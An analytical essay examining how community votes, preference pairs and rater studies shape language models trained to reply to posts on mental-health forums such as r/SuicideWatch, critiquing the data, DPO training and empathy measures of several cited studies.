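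Removal can even reverse what the remaining votes teach. Imagine 20 unsafe comments, each paired with a safe comment from the same thread:

- 16 are blatant, and readers prefer the safe comment in 15 of those pairs.
- 4 are polite and plausible, and readers prefer the unsafe comment in 3 of those pairs.

Across all 20 pairs, the unsafe comment wins 4 times, or 20%. A model that learned one overall preference from these pairs would put the log-odds of the unsafe comment winning at $\log(0.2/0.8) = -1.39$, a clear preference for safe replies. Now suppose the moderators remove 15 of the 16 blatant comments, including the one that won, and no reader changes a vote. Of the 5 unsafe comments left, 3 win, so the log-odds become $\log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41$, a mild preference for unsafe replies.

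The model might instead learn separate preferences for blatant and polite comments. Removal would then only take away most of the evidence against the blatant ones, which other safety training probably covers already. The polite ones would be a problem either way because readers prefer them.

Researchers' filters can add to the effect. Chandra and colleagues excluded collapsed, controversial or low-scoring comments for COPES, which is sensible when choosing material for good replies. But if a researcher also wanted to draw rejected replies from the same set of comments, the filter would remove many of the unsafe ones that readers had caught.

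One remedy would be to treat removal as a label. The Pushshift archive sometimes still has the text of a removed comment, so researchers could pair it with one that moderators left up. But moderators also remove spam, arguments and comments that break a formatting rule, so someone with clinical training would have to pick out the dangerous ones. Researchers would also need to separate comments that moderators removed from those that commenters deleted, since those commenters may not want anyone to use their words.

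### Advice that suited someone else

Advice that is safe for the person who received it can be unsafe for someone else. The nurse who cried after her night shifts wanted to know how to explain this to her partner, and one commenter suggested a first sentence. This was good advice for her, but it could be dangerous for a poster who is afraid of her partner.

DPO can in principle learn the difference, because every pair includes the post, but the post may leave out the detail that makes the advice safe. The nurse might mention only in a later comment that her partner is kind and has been asking what is wrong. Kim and colleagues removed all comments by the original poster, so their data would lack such a detail. They also limited SFT examples to 512 tokens, or very roughly 380 words for the instruction, post and comment together, so longer examples probably lost some of their text.

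Chandra and colleagues removed more of the context when they produced the chosen replies for COPES. They had GPT-4.1 merge the comments into one reply without revealing that it was summarising a thread. Their instructions gave "A common trick is..." as one way to introduce a suggestion, and allowed the model to present a commenter's experience as general knowledge. If one person in the nurse's thread had found it helpful to bring up a problem on a long drive, the merged reply could present this as something that works for people in general.

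One measure Chandra and colleagues used to evaluate their models also rewards this kind of transfer. It split each reply into single suggestions and gave credit for any that closely matched advice in the reference replies to up to ten similar posts from related subreddits. A model could therefore earn credit for giving one poster advice that had suited another. Kim and colleagues do something comparable with their second model, which revises a comment a person has drafted. They include replies to similar posts as examples in the prompt for each revision.

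Much of the advice a model learns from a support forum transfers well to other cases. Suggesting that someone talk to a friend, for example, is rarely dangerous. The risk is greatest when the right answer depends on a fact the poster may not have mentioned, such as a diagnosis, a current medicine or violence at home. A careful commenter would ask about it first. Chandra and colleagues warn that models may overgeneralise from community patterns, and they do not treat good results on COPES as evidence that a model is safe or effective.

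### How far moderation helps

Kim and colleagues chose r/SuicideWatch partly because of its strong moderation and its norms of empathetic, non-judgemental and safety-conscious replies. This is a good answer to the worry about communities that approve of harm, because the forum's guidelines prohibit pro-suicide comments. Its votes should be safer in that respect than those from a forum that exists to support disordered eating.

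Some of the best evidence that moderation helps comes from Wadden and colleagues, who compared two mental health support chat apps built by the same developers. The first had no moderators. The developers closed it and later opened a similar app with a moderator in every chat room. After removing very short conversations, the researchers had 7,079 conversations from the first app and 317 from the second. They used an automated classifier to find insults, threats, obscenity and other toxic language in users' messages.

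The share of toxic messages fell from 5.2% without moderators to 1.0% with them. The amount a moderator wrote made no difference, so users may have behaved better simply because they knew someone was there. The researchers couldn't assign people to the apps at random, but they checked that the topics were similar and that few people had used both.

Whether the result applies to r/SuicideWatch is less clear. The moderators in the chat app were psychology students whom the platform had trained in peer support and paid 15 dollars an hour. They were present throughout each conversation, and many counselled users themselves, with a median of 13 messages per conversation. r/SuicideWatch had only about half a dozen moderators in 2015, so readers could probably see and upvote a comment for hours before anyone reviewed it. Conversations in the apps were also mostly about everyday difficulties at work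 or in relationships, although some users mentioned suicide.

A more basic limitation is that the classifier measured only civility, so a polite comment advising the cook to avoid doctors would pass, as would the joke about television. Wadden and colleagues acknowledge that even the best-intentioned users are not trained for a mental health crisis and may do unintended harm, and they consider trained moderators better suited to severe cases. They think any moderator could discourage bad behaviour, but those who counsel users need appropriate training, which mental health professionals should define.

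Moderation therefore protects unevenly against the four kinds of unsafe advice. Moderators are likely to remove open encouragement of harm if they see it. They will catch a wrong medical claim only if they know it is wrong. Discouragement from care is even harder to moderate, because a member who describes a bad experience with a hospital may be telling the truth and helping others feel understood. A reply that misses a crisis probably breaks no rule.

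The simulated-user experiments suggest that removing the obvious cases may not be enough. Williams and colleagues used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often reduced harmful behaviour, but in the setting about personal problems, the model still learned to encourage harm from borderline conversations that the filter had judged harmless. Mixing in general safety data also did little in that setting, even at up to 75% of the training data. Votes on a fixed set of comments push a model towards harm much less than repeated training on users' ratings does, so moderation may work better as a filter than GPT-4o-mini did. But moderators leave up the comments they considered acceptable or didn't see, and borderline advice would be among those.

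### Replies written by another model

Researchers can create examples of unsafe advice to use as rejected replies if forums supply too few. The invented bad replies in COPES use 11 strategies: emotional invalidation, problematic control, misguided positivity, social undermining, unsolicited advice, shifting the focus to oneself, moralising, belittling the poster's competence, using spiritual ideas to avoid the problem, trivialising distress, and stereotyping.

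All 11 are failings in how one person treats another. None specifically covers a false claim about a medicine, advice to avoid professional help or an overlooked warning sign, so a reply can avoid all 11 and still be dangerous. Some of the failings can overlap with unsafe advice, as when a commenter trivialises the cook's last line and so misses a crisis.

The instructions for these replies may create a further problem. Chandra and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to make the chosen replies empathetic and actionable, and the rejected ones unhelpful and non-actionable. Dangerous advice is often very actionable. A reply that warmly gave the cook three clear steps for managing without a doctor would resemble the chosen replies in COPES much more than the rejected ones.

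The chosen replies can also miss what the commenters missed. Every suggestion GPT-4.1 made had to come from one of the comments. This is a reasonable guard against invented advice, but if nobody in the cook's thread had noticed his last line, the instructions would have given GPT-4.1 no basis for suggesting that he seek urgent help. COPES also leaves out posts that ask medical questions, so a model trained on its pairs has little opportunity to learn how to answer them safely.

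Kim and colleagues excluded crisis advice more directly. To train the model that revises people's drafts, they had GPT-5-nano rewrite comments from r/SuicideWatch to be more supportive, and told it not to suggest any hotline or crisis resource. The trained model's prompt includes the same rule. The instructions also call for natural, conversational language, so the rule was probably meant to avoid stock phrases, and a hotline number by itself can feel like a brush-off. But if a volunteer's draft already contains a number that the poster needs, the rule gives the model a reason to remove it, which conflicts with another instruction to keep useful information from the draft.

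A better set of invented pairs would make safety the only difference between the two replies. For the cook's post, both replies could be equally warm, long and practical about sleep, but only the chosen one would ask what he meant by his last line. In another pair, the replies could differ only in whether they encourage him to see a doctor. The model could then not get these pairs right by preferring the kinder or more detailed reply. Clinicians would have to write or check the pairs, which brings back some of the expert work that votes were meant to avoid, but a few hundred pairs would add comparisons that votes can't reliably supply.

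## What models learn from the pairs

Kim and colleagues trained two models for people who answer posts on r/SuicideWatch. One drafts a response from the post alone, and the researchers used votes to select nearly all of its training data. The other revises a draft that a person has written. Its training did not use votes, so only the drafting model can help show whether training on votes makes a model more supportive.

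### Three rounds of training

Both models start from Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, an open model with about 7 billion weights that its developers had already trained to follow instructions. Kim and colleagues left those weights alone and trained small additions to them, a common method known as low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Each adapted weight matrix $W$ becomes

$$W' = W + sBA,$$

where $s$ is a fixed scale and $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices whose shorter side is the rank. The largest matrices in Mistral's attention layers have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16.8 million weights. An addition of rank 8 has only 65,536 weights to train, and one of rank 64 has 524,288.

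| Round | Training data | Rank | Updates to the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 42,503 high-scoring comments | 8 | about 5,300 |
| First DPO round | 4,390 preference pairs | 64 | about 270 |
| Second DPO round | 675 pairs from human ratings | not reported | about 40 |

The last figure assumes the same batch size as in the first DPO round. The model received the same prompt throughout, with instructions to write a supportive, empathetic and helpful Reddit comment and to be concise "without repeating or over-empathizing".

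The first DPO round added an imitation term to the loss. If the term averages over the tokens of the chosen reply, as is usual, the loss for a pair is

$$L = L_{\text{DPO}} - \frac{1}{|y_c|} \log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x),$$

where $|y_c|$ is the number of tokens in the chosen reply. To see how much the extra term matters, compare how strongly each part of the loss pushes on the log-probability of the chosen reply. The DPO part pushes with a force of $\beta(1 - \sigma(\beta\Delta))$, which is $0.05 \times 0.5 = 0.025$ at the start, and pushes the rejected reply down equally hard. For a chosen reply of 200 tokens, the imitation term adds $1/200 = 0.005$. By the time $\Delta$ reaches 20, the DPO force has fallen to 0.013, while the imitation force is still 0.005. Imitation is therefore the weaker influence, but its share grows as training goes on.

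Much of what the model imitates in the first DPO round was already in its SFT data. Some of the pairs compare the model's own reply with the two highest-scoring comments on a post, and SFT included as many as three of the highest-scoring comments on each post. Any improvement in responses after this round could come from the comparison between chosen and rejected replies or from another pass over popular comments.

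### Longer and more formal

Kim and colleagues compared the drafting model's responses with community comments and with responses from GPT-5-nano:

| Measure | Community comments | GPT-5-nano | After first DPO round | After second DPO round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words per reply | 215 | 155 | 239 | 331 |
| Share of repeated words | 0.429 | 0.488 | 0.612 | 0.704 |
| Formality | 0.528 | 0.626 | 0.975 | 0.976 |
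| Empathy | 0.986 | 0.991 | 0.992 | 0.992 |
| Hope | 0.789 | 0.740 | 0.716 | 0.663 |
| Match with the post's style | 0.911 | 0.928 | 0.923 | 0.942 |
| Similarity to the post's meaning | 0.412 | 0.470 | 0.518 | 0.492 |

Responses grew by 38% between the two DPO rounds, despite the instruction to be concise, and most of the growth was repetition. If the second measure is the share of words that have already occurred in the response, an average response had roughly 93 different words after the first round and 98 after the second, so the extra 92 words added only about five new ones. Longer texts tend to repeat more, but the community comments were shorter than the responses and still had more different words, about 123 out of 215.

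The empathy scores are too close together to be useful. They come from a classifier that other researchers had trained on reactions to news stories, and it gave 0.974 even to the 39-word responses of another baseline, LLaMA-3. The style-match score compares how often the post and the reply use function words such as articles and pronouns. It probably rises with length alone, because these frequencies vary more in short texts. It was only 0.793 in a second sample of community comments, which averaged 33 words. Longer responses may therefore also explain the increase from 0.923 to 0.942. Similarity to the post's meaning fell in the second round, although Kim and colleagues describe the final model as the highest on this measure.

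The model's responses differ most clearly from community comments in formality. A classifier placed the comments about halfway between informal and formal, and the responses almost at the formal end. The model had learned from comments that members of r/SuicideWatch wrote and upvoted, yet its responses were much further from their style than those of GPT-5-nano, which had no such training.

The pairs that used the model's own replies as rejected examples may be the cause, though this is conjecture. If SFT had taught the model to write like a Reddit commenter, these replies were in peer style, and DPO then trained the model to avoid them. The chosen comments were informal too, but the DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two replies, so it can fall because the rejected reply becomes less likely. The probability this frees can go to text that resembles neither reply, such as the polished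 prose an instruction-following model writes by default. The imitation term counteracts this only weakly.

Alternatively, SFT may never have changed Mistral's style much, since it made a single pass over the data with small additions to the weights. The measures after SFT alone would help decide between the two explanations. Informal responses at that stage would point to DPO as the cause of the formal style, while formal ones would suggest that Mistral had it from the start. Kim and colleagues don't report these measures for the model after SFT or for the original Mistral.

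The second DPO round was very unlikely to restore peer style, because about two thirds of its possible pairs set a community comment against a model's response, and participants usually rated the comment lower. The round therefore mostly trained the model toward model-written text. This doesn't explain why responses got longer, since GPT-5-nano's responses were shorter than the comments. Participants may have preferred the longer responses from each system, but Kim and colleagues don't report the lengths of the chosen and rejected replies.

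Kim and colleagues also tested their model on 100 mental health questions from CounselBench. GPT-4.1 rated the overall quality of its responses at 4.74, compared with published scores of 4.57 for GPT-4, 4.89 for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 5.00 for Llama 3.3, which is ten times the size of their model. Their model did worst of the four on unsolicited medical advice (0.10, against 0.01 to 0.05). They emphasise that a 7B model trained purely on community feedback reached this level. But Llama 3.3 scored highest without this training, and they don't report a score for the original Mistral, which might have done nearly as well.

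### Learning from rewrites

Kim and colleagues trained Mistral to revise drafts using GPT-5-nano's rewrites of human comments. They picked up to three comments at random from each post with more than ten comments, and used SFT alone to train the model to turn each comment into its rewrite. The prompt included examples from similar posts, supplied by a search model. They trained the search model to treat the rewrite as a good match for the post and the original human comment as a bad one.

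The trained model's rewrites resemble those of GPT-5-nano, which wrote the rewrites it was trained on. The model lengthened comments from an average of 33 words to 112, compared with 103 for GPT-5-nano, and raised their formality from 0.396 to 0.678, compared with 0.624. In a check of 2,000 training examples, GPT-5-nano's rewrites rarely contradicted the original comments, but the average cosine similarity between the two was only 0.244, on a scale where identical texts score 1. Kim and colleagues call the similarity high, and it does reach 0.835 on another measure, BERTScore. But because the rewrites are about three times as long as the originals, much of their content must be material that the original writer didn't supply.

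The revising model may still be a useful writing tool. But readers' approval didn't influence which comments served as drafts or what counted as an improvement, so we can't learn anything about votes from it.

### Familiar advice, looser topics

Chandra and colleagues report results separately after SFT and after DPO, so the two stages can be compared, which the results for the drafting model don't allow. They trained three small models on COPES: Qwen 3-4B Instruct, Gemma-4-E4B and MediPhi-Instruct, a medical model. The chosen replies in COPES are GPT-4.1's summaries of Reddit comments, and votes were used only to exclude comments with a net score below 1.

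Their main measure is strategy alignment, the share of a response's suggestions that also occur in reference replies to similar posts. With $n$ suggestions in the response, a set $G$ of suggestions from those reference replies, and each suggestion converted to an embedding, the score is

$$A = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\Big[\max_{g \in G} \cos(s_k, g) \geq 0.8\Big],$$

where $s_k$ is the $k$-th suggestion and the bracket counts as 1 if some reference suggestion is close enough, and as 0 otherwise.

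Suppose a response to the nurse who cries after her night shifts tells her to talk to her partner, use the hospital's counselling service, take a walk before bed and keep a diary. If only the first two suggestions occur in the reference replies, the score is 0.5. A response that only tells her to talk to her partner would score 1, because omissions don't lower the score. The measure counts only suggestions, so Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that it can miss support that consists of validation or shared experience, and they don't present it as a measure of overall quality.

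| Model | Before training | After SFT | After SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3-4B Instruct | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| MediPhi-Instruct | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.47 |

SFT produced almost all of the improvement. The test set had 668 posts and scores varied widely between them, so each average has a standard error of about 0.01, which is as large as the changes after DPO. Some of the gain from SFT could come from learning how GPT-4.1 words its advice, because GPT-4.1 wrote both the replies the models imitated and the references, under the same instructions.

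The model probably learned little from DPO because the rejected replies were deliberately unhelpful. A model just trained to imitate considerate summaries is already unlikely to belittle a poster, and making such a reply even less likely doesn't necessarily change what it writes. Chandra and colleagues also used the conservative version of DPO, with a flip rate of 0.1 and $\beta = 0.1$. With these settings, the loss is lowest when $\beta\Delta = \log(0.9/0.1) = 2.2$. This corresponds to a gap $\Delta$ of 22, which may be easy to reach when one reply is so obviously worse.

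DPO did change the responses, though. Chandra and colleagues fitted a topic model, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together, and compared the topics of each response with those of the reference reply to the same post. After SFT, this topical alignment rose in some communities and fell in others for Gemma and MediPhi, and fell in all of them for Qwen. After DPO, it was below the starting level for all three models. Gemma's fell by 32.5% on posts about trauma and abuse, and Qwen's fell by 7.2% to 16.2%, depending on the community.

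Chandra and colleagues describe a move towards broader supportive themes. The two measures can diverge because strategy alignment counts advice from the replies to any of several similar posts, while topical alignment depends on the reply to one particular post. A model can therefore score well on the first by giving advice that suits the kind of problem while responding less closely to what the poster wrote. Votes have a similar weakness, since they tend to favour comments that offer something to every reader, but they can't be the cause here because they had almost no influence on the pairs.

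The gains in strategy alignment also varied greatly by community. The figures are changes relative to each model before training, with SFT alone first and SFT followed by DPO second:

| Community | Gemma | Qwen | MediPhi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trauma and abuse | +90%, +103% | +16%, +20% | +28%, +20% |
| Psychosis and anxiety | +69%, +77% | +57%, +64% | +19%, +20% |
| Compulsive disorders | +20%, +11% | +340%, +398% | 0%, −17% |
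| Coping and therapy | +54%, +43% | +85%, +99% | +10%, +10% |
| Mood disorders | +47%, +44% | +52%, +51% | −5%, −8% |

Qwen's gains on compulsive disorders were enormous because it began with a very low score there, and Chandra and colleagues treat them as an outlier. Among the other four groups of communities, the average gain was smallest for mood disorders, the group that includes r/SuicideWatch. Training also shifted the models' advice from soothing and reframing towards practical steps. Whether this is an improvement depends on the poster and can't be determined from strategy alignment.

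### More votes and larger models

The drafting model learned from only a few thousand pairs, so one might expect a larger collection of votes to give better results. Wang and colleagues tested how far scale helps by training reward models with 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 72 billion weights on 15 million pairs from StackExchange. Their models score replies and don't write any. They then measured the Bradley-Terry loss on test sets unrelated to StackExchange, with results that depended on what the tests required:

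- **Finding flaws.** On replies with planted errors or irrelevant content, the loss fell steadily with more data at all three sizes, roughly following a power law (each doubling of the data reduces the loss by about the same proportion).
- **Recognising correct answers.** On coding, mathematics and factual questions, the largest model improved on every test, the middle one on only some of them, and the smallest on none.
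- **Predicting preferences.** On choices by chatbot users, trained annotators and GPT-4, more votes brought no lasting improvement at any size, and sometimes the loss rose.

The preference tests come closest to peer support, where there is seldom one correct answer. Wang and colleagues suspect that style is part of the reason results on these tests didn't improve with scale. As training went on, their models relied less on length and formatting, while some of the people and models making the choices still favoured longer or richer replies. Correcting for style put the largest model ahead of the middle one, but more training data still didn't help. Results on the trained annotators' choices hardly changed with the correction and didn't improve with scale either, so style can't be the whole explanation.

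Reddit was the weakest source of votes on most of the tests. In a preliminary comparison, Wang and colleagues trained the same 7B model on 800,000 pairs from each site and measured how often it agreed with the labels in several tests, where guessing would give about 50%:

| Source of votes | Chatbot users' choices | RMB (labels mainly from GPT-4) | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 62.8% | 76.7% | 84.4% |
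| StackExchange, mathematics only | 62.9% | 75.0% | 83.3% |
| Quora | 60.2% | 66.1% | 69.0% |
| Reddit | 55.1% | 59.5% | 77.0% |

Votes on answers about mathematics predicted chatbot users' choices better than votes from Reddit did, even though Reddit's topics are much closer to ordinary conversation. On a mathematics forum, a vote probably depends more on whether the answer is good and less on whether it is funny or was posted early. Votes on r/SuicideWatch may be more informative than votes on Reddit as a whole, since members there vote with a more definite purpose, but Wang and colleagues didn't test a support forum.

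They also found that models learn about length first. Early in training, their model picked the right reply in 82% of pairs where the chosen reply was longer, but in only 57% of pairs where it was shorter. With more data, accuracy rose slowly on the pairs with a shorter chosen reply and stayed about the same on the others. One of their training batches held about 10,000 pairs, more than twice as many as all the vote-based and model-output pairs from r/SuicideWatch together. DPO on a language model may behave differently from training a reward model, but a model trained on a small set of pairs seems likely to learn superficial features before subtler ones.

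Votes were more useful as a first stage of training, before better labels. A 7B reward model trained on about 7,000 comparisons by trained annotators identified the better reply in 78.9% of pairs on a test with deceptively well-written bad replies. Training on votes first raised this to 86.6%. Accuracy on chatbot users' choices rose only from 63.3% to 64.9%. A team with a few thousand comparisons by counsellors could try the same sequence, though its gain on support conversations would probably be closer to the smaller of these two.

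### Criteria from professionals

For *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs’ Psycho-Counseling Skills*, Zhang, Eack and Chen (2025) worked with professors of social work and psychiatry, rather than relying on readers, to set out seven principles for a good response to a counselling client. Four are fairly basic: empathy, relevance, clarity and safety. The other three are whether a response helps clients explore their own thoughts, supports their autonomy and fits how ready they are to change. By these principles, the question about sleep in the exam thread, which got no upvotes, would probably rate higher than the slogan that got 60 points.

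Their dataset, PsychoCounsel-Preference, covers 26,483 statements by clients. For each statement, four models from a pool of 20 wrote responses, and GPT-4o scored these from 1 to 5 on every principle. The researchers kept pairs whose average scores were at least one point apart, which gave 34,329 training pairs. The criteria therefore reflect professional judgement, but the labels come from GPT-4o. Two psychotherapists checked 200 pairs. One agreed with the labels on 184 and the other on 170, and they agreed with each other on 174. This agreement was much higher than that between votes and rated quality on mental health subreddits, but the one-point minimum had already removed the difficult cases.

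Zhang and colleagues compared each trained model's responses with GPT-4o's, again using GPT-4o as the judge. These are the shares of comparisons that versions of Llama 3.1 8B won:

| Training | No length limit | Similar length to GPT-4o's responses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.3% | 18.5% |
| DPO on the dataset | 72.9% | 49.3% |
| Repeated DPO on the model's own responses | 87.0% | 77.0% |

For the last row, the model wrote eight responses to each statement. A reward model trained on the dataset picked the best and the worst, which formed new pairs for the next round. The gains are large, and they can't come from the prompt or the original model, because the first row includes both. The second column shows how much length can contribute. The model trained directly on the dataset beat GPT-4o comfortably without a length limit, but only matched it with one.

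GPT-4o both labeled the training data and judged the results, so some of the improvement may come from learning GPT-4o's preferences. As a partial check, the two psychotherapists compared the best model with GPT-4o on 200 pairs of responses. They mostly preferred the trained model and agreed with GPT-4o's verdict in 82.5% of cases. However, they found GPT-4o clearer in 80% of comparisons without a length limit, and the trained model clearer in 66% of comparisons with one. A similar limit during generation would be easy to test on the drafting model, which writes 331-word responses.

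The two projects don't provide a direct comparison of professional criteria with votes, because they also differ in their base models, the number of pairs and the people they serve. Both replies in each PsychoCounsel-Preference pair come from models, so a model trained on these pairs can't learn from them to tell human from machine writing. A fair test would label the same pairs of replies once by votes and once by the seven principles, then train the same model on each set of labels.

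### Did the votes do the work?

Suppose that raters like the drafting model's responses. To credit the votes, one would have to rule out the original Mistral, the prompt, imitation of ordinary comments, the pairs made from the model's own replies and the human ratings in the last round. Kim and colleagues compare their model with community comments, GPT-5-nano and LLaMA-3, and none of these isolates the effect of votes. The following comparisons would:

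| Missing comparison | What a difference would show |
|---|---|
| The original Mistral with the same prompt | Training as a whole changed how raters see the responses |
| The model after SFT alone, judged by human raters | DPO added something to imitation |
| The same training with votes shuffled within each thread | The votes carried useful information |
| The first DPO round with model-output pairs but no vote pairs | Comparisons between human comments mattered |
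| The second DPO round directly after SFT | The first DPO round added something to the ratings |

A comparison with SFT alone would help show whether DPO improved the drafting model. In COPES, DPO after SFT made almost no difference to strategy alignment, and in Cho, Park and Lee's experiments, LLaMA did worse after ordinary DPO on Reddit votes than after SFT alone. The drafting model may already have learned most of what raters liked from SFT, or DPO may have made it worse in some respects.

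Shuffling the scores is the most direct way to test what the votes contribute. A researcher would randomly reassign the net scores among the comments in each thread, then select the SFT examples and build the pairs by the same rules. This would break the link between a comment and its score while keeping the posts, the prompt, the number of updates and the style of the forum the same. Raters could then compare how a model trained with the real scores and one trained with the shuffled scores respond to the same new posts. With 400 comparisons, the result would be accurate to within about 5 percentage points, enough to detect a 60% preference for the model trained with real scores but not a 52% one. If raters had no preference, the score filter and the margin would have contributed nothing they could notice.

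Kim and colleagues don't report how many of the 4,390 pairs include the model's own reply. If most do, the first DPO round mainly taught the model to distinguish popular human comments from its own writing. In those pairs, votes only determine which comments count as popular.

A useful check that needs no raters is to set aside some vote pairs before training and test whether the trained model favours the comment with more votes. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar test of widely used open models. It measured ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model gives the chosen reply a higher probability than the rejected one. Most preference-trained models scored below 60% on common datasets, including the Reddit votes in SHP. Some of these models may not have been trained on those datasets, but Chen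 and colleagues also found that DPO rarely reverses a wrong ranking in its own training data.

The DPO loss can fall sharply while the model still gives the rejected comment a higher probability than the chosen one. Suppose that after SFT the rejected comment's log-probability is 50 higher. This can easily happen when the chosen comment is longer, since every extra token lowers its probability. Let $\Delta$ be the chosen comment's gain in log-probability relative to the rejected one during DPO. If $\Delta$ reaches 20, the loss falls by more than half, which looks like successful training, but the rejected comment is still ahead by 30. To reverse the order, $\Delta$ would have to exceed 50 and the loss would have to drop below 0.08.

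Because length affects raw probabilities so strongly, a fairer measure is the share of held-out pairs for which $\Delta$ is positive, meaning that training favoured the chosen comment more than the rejected one. Kim and colleagues report neither figure. A share near 50% would mean that the model had learned nothing general from the votes. If the share were higher, the next step would be to split the pairs by which comment is longer, as Wang and colleagues did. A model that succeeds only when the chosen comment is longer has probably learned to prefer longer comments.

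## How raters judge empathy

The best evidence that readers like the drafting model's responses comes from people whom Kim and colleagues paid to rate them. These participants gave the responses about the same marks for empathy as GPT-5-nano's, and much higher marks than community comments. What follows from this depends on the kind of empathy they rated, because the word covers at least three things:

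- Expressed empathy: the reply contains words that convey concern or understanding, and a trained reader can point to them.
- Perceived empathy: the reply seems empathetic to a rater, who is usually a bystander.
- Felt empathy: the poster feels that somebody has understood them.

A reply can have one kind of empathy without the others. Suppose a nurse posts that she cries after her night shifts and wants to tell her partner but lacks the words. Someone replies that it must be lonely to hide this from her partner. The reply expresses empathy because it names a feeling, and a paid participant may well find it warm, but the nurse may feel that the commenter hasn't read her post.

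Felt empathy, meaning the empathy a poster perceives in a reply, is the hardest kind to measure. Sharma, Miner and colleagues (2020), in *A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support*, studied expressed empathy and acknowledged that posters may perceive it differently. They considered asking people in distress for ratings difficult and ethically risky, so they relied on psychotherapy research, in which expressed empathy correlates strongly with good outcomes. That research concerns therapists and their clients, so the link may be weaker for a single written reply from a stranger.

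### Three ways to express empathy

Together with clinical psychologists, Sharma and colleagues adapted existing empathy scales to written support. Their framework, EPITOME, distinguishes three mechanisms, each of which a reply can use weakly or strongly. These are invented replies to the nurse:

| Mechanism | What the reply does | Weak | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reaction | Expresses warmth, compassion or concern | "It'll get better." | "I felt so sad reading this." |
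| Interpretation | Shows an understanding of what the poster feels or has been through | "I get what you mean." | "You must be worn out by the time you get home." |
| Exploration | Asks about feelings or experiences the post leaves out | "What's going on?" | "Are you worried about how he'll react?" |

Raters score each mechanism 0 if it is absent, 1 if weak and 2 if strong, so a reply can score up to 6. If the replier describes a similar experience of their own, that counts as a strong interpretation. A reply that only gives advice or facts scores 0.

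Under these rules, comment B in the nurse's thread, about the commenter's own night shifts, would probably score 2. The slogan about being stronger than she knows might score 1 as a weak emotional reaction. Comment E, which dismisses her, would score 0. So would comment C, because it only suggests a first sentence she could say to her partner, though it may be the most useful comment in the thread. The rules would also reward a language model for falsely claiming to have worked night shifts.

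People can learn to apply the scheme fairly consistently. Sharma and colleagues hired eight freelancers, trained them over the phone for up to an hour in total, and gave them feedback on 50 to 100 practice posts. The freelancers then labelled 10,143 post-reply pairs from TalkLife and Reddit. Their agreement averaged 0.69 on Cohen's kappa, compared with about 0.60 in earlier work on face-to-face therapy. On Reddit, 43% of the replies contained a strong interpretation, 12% a strong exploration and 5% a strong emotional reaction.

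The researchers also trained a classifier on these labels and applied it to 235,000 interactions on TalkLife, where posters can "like" a reply. The average reply scored 1.09 out of 6. Posters gave 45% more likes to replies with strong empathy than to replies with none. But replies with a strong exploration received 44% fewer likes than replies without one, and 47% more answers. Part of the reason is that people answer questions and like kind remarks. A model trained on likes would still learn to stop asking questions, though posters were willing to answer them. Votes on Reddit could have the same effect.

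Another weakness of automatic scores for expressed empathy is that they depend little on the post. When Sharma and colleagues removed the post from their classifier's input, its accuracy on Reddit fell by less than one percentage point for each mechanism, though it became noticeably worse at identifying the rarer levels of exploration. *The Muddy Waters of Modeling Empathy in Language* (2025) cites a later study that found such models tend to ignore what the person seeking support wrote. A sympathetic sentence can therefore score just as well when its writer has misread the post.

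### What the participants rated

Kim and colleagues measured perceived empathy by recruiting 210 people through Prolific, a platform for paid online studies, to rate 1,680 post-response pairs, an average of eight each. In the first phase, participants rated community comments, responses from GPT-5-nano and responses from the drafting model after its first DPO round. In the second phase, responses from the drafting model after its second DPO round replaced those from the earlier version.

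For each response, participants said how far they agreed with five statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

- Readability: the response is clear and easy to understand.
- Empathy: it "shows empathy by acknowledging the post".
- Connection: it builds a sense of connection or warmth with the poster.
- Actionability: it offers practical guidance or perspectives.
- Safety: it avoids harmful, judgemental or risky suggestions.

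The empathy statement, as worded, is easy to satisfy, because a response can acknowledge a post by summarising it. In EPITOME's terms, this statement is closest to interpretation, and the one about connection is closest to emotional reaction. No statement corresponds to exploration, so a response that asks the nurse a careful question can earn marks for warmth but not for exploration.

These are the average ratings for empathy, connection and actionability:

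| | Comments | GPT-5-nano | Drafting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy, first phase | 2.93 | 4.27 | 4.36 |
| Empathy, second phase | about 2.1 | 4.34 | 4.41 |
| Connection, first phase | 2.69 | 3.87 | 3.98 |
| Connection, second phase | 1.94 | 3.97 | 4.06 |
| Actionability, first phase | 2.28 | 4.39 | 4.04 |
| Actionability, second phase | 1.80 | 4.32 | 4.24 |

(The figure of 2.1 follows from the reported gain of 106% over the comments.) In the first phase, readability averaged 3.68 for the comments, 4.62 for GPT-5-nano and 4.50 for the drafting model. In the second phase, the drafting model's readability rating was 15% higher than the comments'. Participants also rated both models well above the comments on safety.

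In both phases, paid readers found the models' responses much more empathetic than the comments people wrote on r/SuicideWatch, and the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. This doesn't show that training on votes produced the difference, because GPT-5-nano had no such training and has nearly the same lead over the comments.

### Why the gain seemed to double

Kim and colleagues report that the drafting model scored 48% higher than the comments on connection in the first phase and 109% higher in the second. The model's lead grew by 0.83 points, from 1.29 to 2.12, but about 90% of that increase came from a 0.75-point fall in the comments' rating. The model's own rating rose by only 0.08 points, so the higher percentage does not show that the second DPO round more than doubled the benefit.

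We can only guess why the comments did so much worse. The two phases used different posts, and so different comments, and the comments in the second phase may have been weaker. If participants saw the responses to a post side by side, the second model's longer responses could also have made short comments look thin.

Percentages make the change look more dramatic than it was, and they depend on the number the scale starts at. If Kim and colleagues had numbered the same five answers from 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5, the gains in connection would have been 76% and 225%, but the lead in points would have been the same.

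GPT-5-nano is a better comparison than the comments. It had no extra training between the phases, so changes in its ratings show the effect of the new posts and participants. Its connection rating rose by 0.09, slightly more than the drafting model's. Its empathy rating rose by 0.07, compared with 0.05 for the drafting model. There is no sign that the second DPO round improved either rating.

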